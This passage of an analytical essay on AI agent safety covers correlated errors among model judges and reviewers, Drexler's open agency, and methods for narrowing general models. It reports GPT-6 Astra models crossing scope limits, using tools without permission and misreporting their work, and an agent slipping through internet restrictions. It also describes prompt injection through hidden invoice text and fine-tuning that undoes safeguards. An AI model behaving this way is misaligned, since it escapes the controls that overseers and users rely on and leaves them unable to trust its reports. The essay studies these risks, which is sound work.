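The researchers then had nine models judge the answers of 39 models without access to the correct answers. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A model reviewing other models' work can therefore favor similar ones without identifying them or having any intent to help them.

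Two studies from 2026 estimate how much a panel of judges is really worth. They convert *k* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ* into an equivalent number of independent votes:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

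Some of these errors may be due more to the questions than to the models. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and two-thirds of the items were ones on which people disagreed moderately or a lot. But Kohli found that item difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8 independent votes, so they were much more independent than the models, though not fully.

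In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models by having them pick the better of two responses. The table gives results for 400 pairs.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Independent votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
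| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven together | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models came from three different companies, but their errors were more alike than those of the three Gemini models. In the formula for the water company's reviewers, a correlation of 0.56 means that about 5.6% of faults would get through, slightly more than in the invented example. The correlation depends on the task, though, so it may differ between choosing between two responses and finding a flaw in code.

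All three groups of researchers found that better models make more similar mistakes, but it is unclear why. Hossain and colleagues tested whether a common form of reinforcement learning was a cause by applying it to three small models, but the correlation between their errors fell slightly. Better models may no longer make the easy errors, on which models used to differ, but still make the hard ones. If so, the overlap is partly a side effect of progress, and two better models still make fewer errors in common than two weaker ones.

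### Shared mistakes in code

The water company's problem is closer to experiments on programming. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied teams in which one agent writes code and a panel of others reviews it. Certain security flaws repeatedly got past the panel, and many were the same across models. The redirecting payment link is an example of one such flaw. After approving the code for release, the panel also tended to miss flaws that the writing agent reintroduced in later rounds.

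To measure how much sharing a model contributes to joint errors, researchers have to compare agents that share a model with agents that don't. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) says it is "no longer a conjecture" that agents with the same base model may fail together. One study it describes found joint errors about 3.5 times as common as independence would predict, but the agents were conventional statistical programs, and the researchers did not vary whether they shared a model.

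Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared groups of programs from the same model with groups from different models. They had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and simulated votes among several programs for the same problem. They then calculated each vote's improvement as a share of what it would have been if the programs' errors were independent. Groups of five programs from different models achieved 44% of that improvement, compared with 24% for groups of five from the same model. Programs from the same model were especially likely to fail together on unusual inputs, such as the largest value a problem allowed, which are also the inputs a reviewer most needs to think of.

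Customers want accuracy as well as independence. The same-model groups gave a fully correct result 94% of the time, compared with 91% for the mixed groups, probably because more of the same-model groups used good models. Similarly, the three leading judges in the table did better on their own than when combined with eight weaker judges. A company that looks only at average accuracy may therefore have good reason to use its best model in every role, but it won't notice the loss of independent checks until a fault occurs that every copy of the model misses.

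### A common ancestor

Products with different names may also be built on the same model. Barnett pointed out in 2023 that if most AI services are modified versions of a few foundation models, problems in a base model may carry over to all the services built on it and spread through the economy. The water company could buy its coding agent and its reviewing agent from different suppliers and find that both suppliers had adapted the same base model.

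He also saw an advantage in how few firms can afford to build the leading foundation models. This makes their development easier to control, which he thought might roughly cancel out the drawback. Concentration helps once someone has found a fault, since a correction to the base model can reach every later product built on it. But reviewers derived from the same base model are poorly equipped to find the fault in the first place. The two effects would cancel out only if the few developers, or the people overseeing them, had another way to look for faults.

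### How much diversity a company can restore

The usual reply is that a company can make its agents differ by giving them different instructions, giving them different information, or using agents from different developers. The evidence is much stronger for some of these measures than for others.

Different instructions seem to help the least. Nogueira and colleagues used three prompts: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Mixing them raised the share of the available improvement achieved only from 42% to 44%. Kohli also found about the same number of independent votes with different prompts, and Hossain and colleagues found that judges were equally correlated whether or not they shared a style of prompt. However, these prompts mostly changed how a model approached the same job. Telling a reviewer to attack the code, or giving it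 a list of known flaws to look for, might help more, but these experiments didn't test that.

Giving agents different information looks more promising, but there is less evidence for it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that a separate tester helps only if it doesn't inherit the builder's understanding of the job. Suppose the water company's instructions say that late fees begin "after 30 days", and the agent writing the code counts from the date of the bill when the company meant the due date. A tester that reads this code will probably write tests that confirm the mistake. A tester that sees only the instructions might read them differently, though a copy of the same model may well misread them in the same way. The paper leaves open whether separating the information is enough or whether the tester must also run on a different model.

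There is better evidence for using different models, and it shows a partial benefit. In the programming experiment, mixing models nearly doubled the share of the available improvement that was achieved, but more than half was still not achieved. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, found something similar with much more capable systems. They collected 48 programs written by agents from several companies, in three programming languages, and ran each on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs made the same mistake, calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

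Even so, taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The average for single programs is a little misleading because one very bad program accounted for more than half of their failures. Two better programs can easily outvote a bad one, but they can't correct a mistake they share, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

Choosing models of different ability may help more than choosing models from different companies. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of a leading model and a small open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07. On a second set of questions, about safety, all eleven judges together scored 71.3%, compared with 68.0% for the three leading models. The water company could therefore add a cheap, weaker model as an extra reviewer that can raise an alarm. This would work for flaws the weaker model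 can understand, but it would probably also produce more false alarms.

None of these studies included specialists that developers had trained from scratch for different jobs, so they can't show how independent Drexler's services would have been, though the services would probably not have been fully independent. In the 1986 experiment that Ron and colleagues repeated, 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same program without communicating. Their programs also failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, partly because some of the calculations were hard for everyone.

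## Making a general model narrow again

A company can buy a general model and use only some of its abilities. This was Drexler's main reply to language models in 2023. He had pictured specialized systems providing specialized services, but language models were a single general technology that provided many services. Developers adapt that technology to particular jobs, through further training or just a prompt, and he argued that this makes it perform better, cost less and behave more reliably.

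That is a good argument about roles, but much of the safety in his 2019 report came from limits on what the system itself was able to do. An accountant who only handles invoices has a narrow role but could still understand the payroll files, whereas a program that can only find totals on a page couldn't, even if someone gave it the files. Developers can try to limit a general model's role, as with the accountant, or its abilities, as with the program, and the methods differ a great deal in how much of the model they change.

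### General models in an open agency

Drexler's open agency model gives the role-based approach its fullest form. It suits projects that need many skills over a long time, such as building a factory. One might go like this:

1. The company's managers write the goal, budget and constraints into a prompt, and several models return a dozen plans.
2. Other models compare the plans and look for faults.
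3. The managers choose one plan and discard the rest.
4. Agents carry out small parts of it, such as ordering steel or applying for a permit, each with its own schedule and budget.
5. Separate systems check the results, and the managers revise the plan.

Drexler expects a planning model to have no standing goal to defend when the managers change their minds, because it takes its goal from the prompt. It also has to write its plan in a form that another system can carry out, so people can often read the plan too. He suggests rejecting poorly explained plans. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he has people choose among the plans with advice from AI systems, and argues that the structure can be trustworthy even if no single component is. He compares it to spaceflight, where a spacecraft reaches the Moon even though nobody understands the whole project.

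The structure mainly limits authority. The agent ordering steel gets a budget for steel, but if it is an instance of a general model, it can also write software and impersonate a supplier. Drexler's open agency therefore works only as well as the boundaries between its roles. He was wary of filling those roles with agents built on language models. In a note to his 2023 essay on open agencies, he called such agents opaque and unitary, and "perhaps not the best point of departure for developing safe AI", though companies have since built many of them.

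### Leventov's objection

Drexler wrote in 2023 that he knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents, meaning single agents that plan, decide and act for themselves, have superior value. Roman Leventov replied that people will build them anyway because they are attractive commercially, and later militarily and politically. He argued that they are faster because an open agency takes longer to complete each OODA loop, a military name for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. He concluded that defenders may need "guardian" agents that respond as fast as a rogue agent acts.

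Suppose a single agent makes a decision every two minutes, while an open agency needs half an hour for proposals, criticism and a human decision. During an eight-hour cyberattack, the agent makes 240 decisions and the agency makes 16. Even if each of the agency's decisions is better, most will be based on a situation that has already changed.

Another participant in the discussion answered that weapons engineers would never accept a self-modifying system, since the system they tested might not be the one they ended up using. Someone replied that self-modification was beside the point, because a unitary agent's advantage comes from keeping the whole situation in one context and coordinating its moves on every front, which it can do with fixed weights. The same person conceded that some contests, such as propaganda, move slowly enough for an agency to keep up.

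Leventov's objection concerns whether people will stick to an open agency, and it mostly doesn't affect Drexler's claims about safety. Drexler already accepts single agents for narrow tasks that need fast decisions, such as driving, and he thought people would probably develop general agents. The objection is strongest where an opponent can exploit delay. A factory's building permit takes months, so a manager can spend half an hour comparing plans without meaningfully delaying the project. Even so, many businesses will find managers' time expensive and will be tempted to let the agents decide.

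### Role instructions

The simplest way to narrow a model is to tell it what its job is. A developer adds instructions to the model's context, such as "You process invoices. Record these five fields and do nothing else." The weights stay the same, but the instructions change how likely each continuation is, as any text in the context does.

Role instructions don't fully restore any of the four kinds of specialization. They describe a limit on the model's authority but rely on the model to follow it. They take almost no effort to write and a developer can change them in a minute, so nearly everyone uses them.

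Typically, the model fails by understanding the limit and crossing it anyway. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in the AI Security Institute's simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope but took it on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. Clearer instructions might keep the model from claiming that an action wasn't forbidden, but they probably wouldn't keep it from deciding that the action was harmless.

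OpenAI had a related problem with the next version. News broke on September 28, 2026, that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in an interview that appears in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it would proceed without asking the user for permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. It was also less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done.

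Jain described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a model meets an obstacle during a task. Suppose this happens in 100 jobs, and there is a permitted way around the obstacle in 90 of them but only a forbidden one in the other 10. A model that always stops never oversteps, but it abandons 90 jobs it could have finished properly. A model that always continues finishes those 90 but oversteps in the other 10. Training that changes only how readily the model continues moves it between these extremes. To do well on both counts, it has to learn which obstacles it may get around, which is much harder to teach.

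The decision is only moderate evidence about instructions. The press accounts include no rates and no claim that the model broke explicit orders. By acting without asking, it may have violated only what a user would reasonably expect. It seems more telling that GPT-6.1 Astra got worse in this respect while getting better at its work. A company could have written a role for GPT-6 Astra, tested it carefully, and then found that the same words restrained the new version less well. The company might also have been slow to notice if it relied on the agent's own account of its work.

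Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI intends to find out what caused the regression. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said that this model follows the user's directions more closely when it produces documents and spreadsheets. That is welcome, but it doesn't show that the model will stay out of other people's files.

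### Tools and permissions

An agent model opens a file by writing a request, which the software around it can carry out or refuse. An administrator can therefore give an invoice agent an account that can only read one folder and add rows to one table. A request for the payroll folder then returns an error, whatever the reason for it. This restores limited authority, and unlike a role instruction, it works even if the model doesn't comply.

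The main drawback of narrowing a general model is the work of finding out what a job needs. If the permissions are too tight, the agent keeps stopping and someone has to deal with each exception, so administrators are tempted to widen them. Every tool they withhold also removes some of the resourcefulness that the customer is paying for.

Permissions usually fail because they leave gaps. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and sent a query to a public chatbot. Mint reports that new monitoring flagged the query within 15 minutes and that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Bloomberg reports that by the time training resumed, the company had cut off all internet access for those models. A complete block is far easier to check than a filter that lets some traffic through. It works for a training run, but the town engineer's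 agent from the first example couldn't have found any river readings without the web.

Developers can also set different permissions for different customers. OpenAI's *path to astra* describes giving GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a group of testers, then to a wider program for defensive work. OpenAI also trained the model to respect safety restrictions and added monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorized activity. These measures control who can use the abilities but don't remove them from the model, so if the controls fail, a user or the agent itself may have all of them at once.

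Even perfect permissions don't determine what an agent does within them. An invoice agent that is allowed to add rows to a table can add false ones. Digital Trends makes this distinction about Nvidia's new products OpenShell and Sentry, which could help contain agents, but OpenAI would still have to fix how its models behave within the boundaries.

### Fine-tuning for one task

A company can also train a general model further on its own task, perhaps with 5,000 invoices and the correct fields for each. This fine-tuning has a limited objective, but earlier stages of training rewarded other things, so it only partly restores this kind of specialization. Most firms can afford the examples and computing, but they may have to repeat the work whenever they move to a newer base model.

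After fine-tuning on invoices, the model will probably answer most requests by looking for invoice fields. It often still has its other abilities, though it may seem to have forgotten them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities. Brief training on a related task can bring back a hidden ability.

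Fine-tuning can unintentionally undo limits that someone else put in. *Deep Ignorance* tested circuit breaking, a form of extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material but preserves its processing of harmless text. It initially suppressed knowledge of dangerous biology quite well, but the suppression quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles. A firm that fine-tunes a downloadable model on its invoices might weaken a safeguard in the same way and have no reason to check.

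### Cutting a general model down

Distillation and pruning aim to limit the model's abilities, which the outer methods leave unchanged, by producing a different and usually smaller network. In distillation, a developer can train a small student model to imitate a large teacher model on only one task. In pruning, the developer estimates how much each part of a network contributes to the task, deletes the parts that contribute least, and trains the rest to recover lost skill.

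They would matter less if developers could train specialists from scratch. The puzzle experiment by Michaud and colleagues suggests why this can be hard. Networks learned a 16-digit puzzle far more easily when they were also trained on its four-digit parts. To check whether the networks were combining the answers to those parts, the researchers varied the number of layers. Networks with two hidden layers can compute the partial answers in one layer and combine them in the next, and 27 of 40 learned the hard puzzle. With one hidden layer, 19 of 40 learned it, and much more slowly. None of the 40 networks trained only on the hard puzzle learned it, so the broader training must also have helped in some way that doesn't depend on combining answers layer by layer.

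A specialist built from scratch may still have every skill that makes up its task, and how much this matters depends on the task. Reading an invoice requires skills like recognizing digits, dates and currencies, which are harmless. But a service built from scratch to repair security flaws would still understand how attacks work, even if it lacked knowledge of virology or contract law.

Michaud and colleagues compared pruning, distillation and training from scratch as ways of making a small, specialized network. They started with a network that had two layers of 1,200 neurons and recognized all ten handwritten digits with 98.7% accuracy. The small network had to recognize only the even digits, with at least 97% accuracy. For the same amount of training data, pruning produced smaller networks than the other two methods. Only pruning could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

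The researchers then tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model, into a specialist in Python code. Pruning again did best, needing much less training data to reach a given quality at a given size than a new network trained from scratch, with or without a larger teacher model. The researchers call this result tentative, and it assumes that the general model has already been trained.

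Anyone who hopes to use pruning for safety should worry that, after some retraining, networks that had lost randomly chosen parts did about as well as networks that had lost the parts that mattered least for Python. The model apparently has no Python section that a developer could keep, so it may have no hacking section to delete. The researchers showed that pruning is an efficient way to make specialists, but they didn't test the pruned digit and Python models on anything outside the chosen task, so it's unclear how narrow those models are.

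They did test this in the puzzle networks, whose skills were often entangled. After they pruned a network to keep one of two hard puzzles, a little further training could often bring back some skill at the other. A different approach worked better. Before pruning, they continued training on the wanted puzzle while penalizing the network for every neuron it used:

total cost = *L* + *λ* Σ √(Σ *θ*ᵢ²)

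*L* measures errors on the wanted puzzle, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The inner sum adds the squares of all the weights *θ*ᵢ attached to one neuron, and the outer sum runs over the neurons. A neuron stops adding to the penalty only when all its weights reach zero, so the training tends to shut down whole neurons. After 10,000 steps of this training, the researchers could prune more heavily, and the unwanted skill no longer came back.

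This is nearly the remedy Drexler proposed in 2019, when he suggested counting computation as more expensive than it is. It can work, at least in a small network whose unwanted skill shares nothing essential with the wanted one. But on the Llama model the penalty slightly worsened performance, and the researchers found it more efficient overall to prune directly and retrain. A developer who cares only about cost would therefore skip the penalty, even though it removed the unwanted skill in the puzzles.

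Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a general model is a large collection of separate circuits for separate tasks or whether its skills all come from one unified way of solving problems. If the circuits are separate, developers should be able to transfer the few they need into a strong specialist. If the skills are unified, a specialist that matches the general model on its own task may need most of the general model.

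### Leaving things out of the training data

The most thorough method is to keep a model from learning certain things in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* tests this on knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, using less dangerous facts as a stand-in. The method restores one feature of narrow systems, limited knowledge, and resembles what Drexler called knowledge metering.

O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model compile a list of warning terms from 24,453 scientific documents. The filter kept about 92% of the general training documents because they contained too few of these terms to be flagged. The stricter version of the filter removed all the others. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage of training and restored nearly half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

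They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. On the original biology test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the researchers also had the models rate each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and they showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

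The filtering was also hard to undo by retraining. People who download a model can retrain it however they like, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning had usually been enough to undo earlier safeguards. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text. The researchers admit that this attack doesn't take much work, since it ran in about 17 hours on two processors. But an attacker would also need suitable text, and the public biology datasets and tests that the researchers used had cost more than $200,000 to create.

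Filtering doesn't stop a model from using facts supplied in its context. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions, each with a short scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining the abstracts with further fine-tuning defeated every defense the researchers tried.

This is a serious problem for agents, since searching for missing information is part of their job. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who wants dangerous facts could use the search engine directly, so a model that looks them up adds little. That is reassuring about misuse by people, but less so about an agent that chooses its own way to reach a goal, because the agent itself does the searching. Filtering would need to be combined with limits on what the agent may look up.

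The same weakness can be useful, because a company could keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights and store it in a separate database that the model can access only when working for trusted users. A vaccine laboratory could then use the knowledge without the general public having access to it. If only the weights leaked, they would reveal much less than those of a model trained on everything and restricted by permissions.

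Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on conduct. Other groups removed rude and harmful text from training data, and some of the resulting models were easier to provoke into bad behavior than models trained on that text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a few documents. A habit of getting around obstacles is not that kind of fact, and neither is hacking skill if it grows out of general programming skill. The models O'Brien and colleagues studied were also small, had no training as chatbots or agents, and answered only test questions. Filtering is a modest expense for a developer who is about to train a new model, but a prohibitive one for nearly everyone else, who would have to retrain from scratch.

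### Two ways to process an invoice

Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a month and wants a system to copy the supplier, order number, date, amount and bank account from each one into a payment table. It could use a general model with permission to read the invoice folder and add rows to the table. Or it could use a small network, trained from scratch on invoices, that can only mark where each field is on the page.

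| What happens | General model limited by permissions | Specialist without the ability |
|---|---|---|
| A forged invoice gives a criminal's bank account | May copy it | May copy it |
| A decimal comma makes an amount look 100 times too large | May copy it, but might notice that the sum is absurd | May copy it |
| Hidden text on the page says to enter a different bank account | May obey | Can't obey, but may pick up the wrong number |
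| The order number is missing | May search the folder for it, or make one up | Leaves a blank, or marks the wrong number |
| A supplier changes its layout | Usually copes | May fail |
| An administrator adds access to company email by mistake | Could read and send messages | Has no way to use it |

Both systems can send money to the wrong place, which is the most ordinary kind of harm. This can happen while they do their assigned job, so neither limited permissions nor missing abilities prevent it. The company needs a separate check, such as calling the supplier whenever its bank account changes.

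Text hidden in an invoice affects the general model and the specialist differently because the specialist has never learned to follow instructions. The general model receives its instructions and the invoice as one stream of text, so it has to work out which parts are orders and which are data, and it can get this wrong. Permissions would stop it from emailing the supplier list to a stranger, but not from entering a stranger's account number, because entering account numbers is part of its task.

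The email mistake shows the difference most clearly, because only permissions keep the general model out of the company's mail, and one careless click can give it access. The specialist would still be safe if it had every password in the company, because it can't use email. A general model fine-tuned or pruned for invoices falls somewhere between the two, and the company can't tell where without testing it on tasks unrelated to invoices.

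The specialist is safer but leaves more work for people. In an invented example, a specialist that fails on 3% of 10,000 invoices a month leaves 300 for a clerk, who needs 25 hours to handle them at five minutes each. A general model that fails on 0.5% leaves about four hours of work. A company with similar figures would be weighing 21 hours of a clerk's time each month against a small chance of a much larger loss, and many would choose the general model.

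The company could also use both models, and send the general one only the 300 invoices that the specialist can't read. The general model would then see only 3% of the invoices, but the company would have to guard those 300 as carefully as if the general model read all 10,000. A criminal who understands the arrangement can make an invoice odd enough for the specialist to reject, so that its hidden text goes to the model that can follow it.
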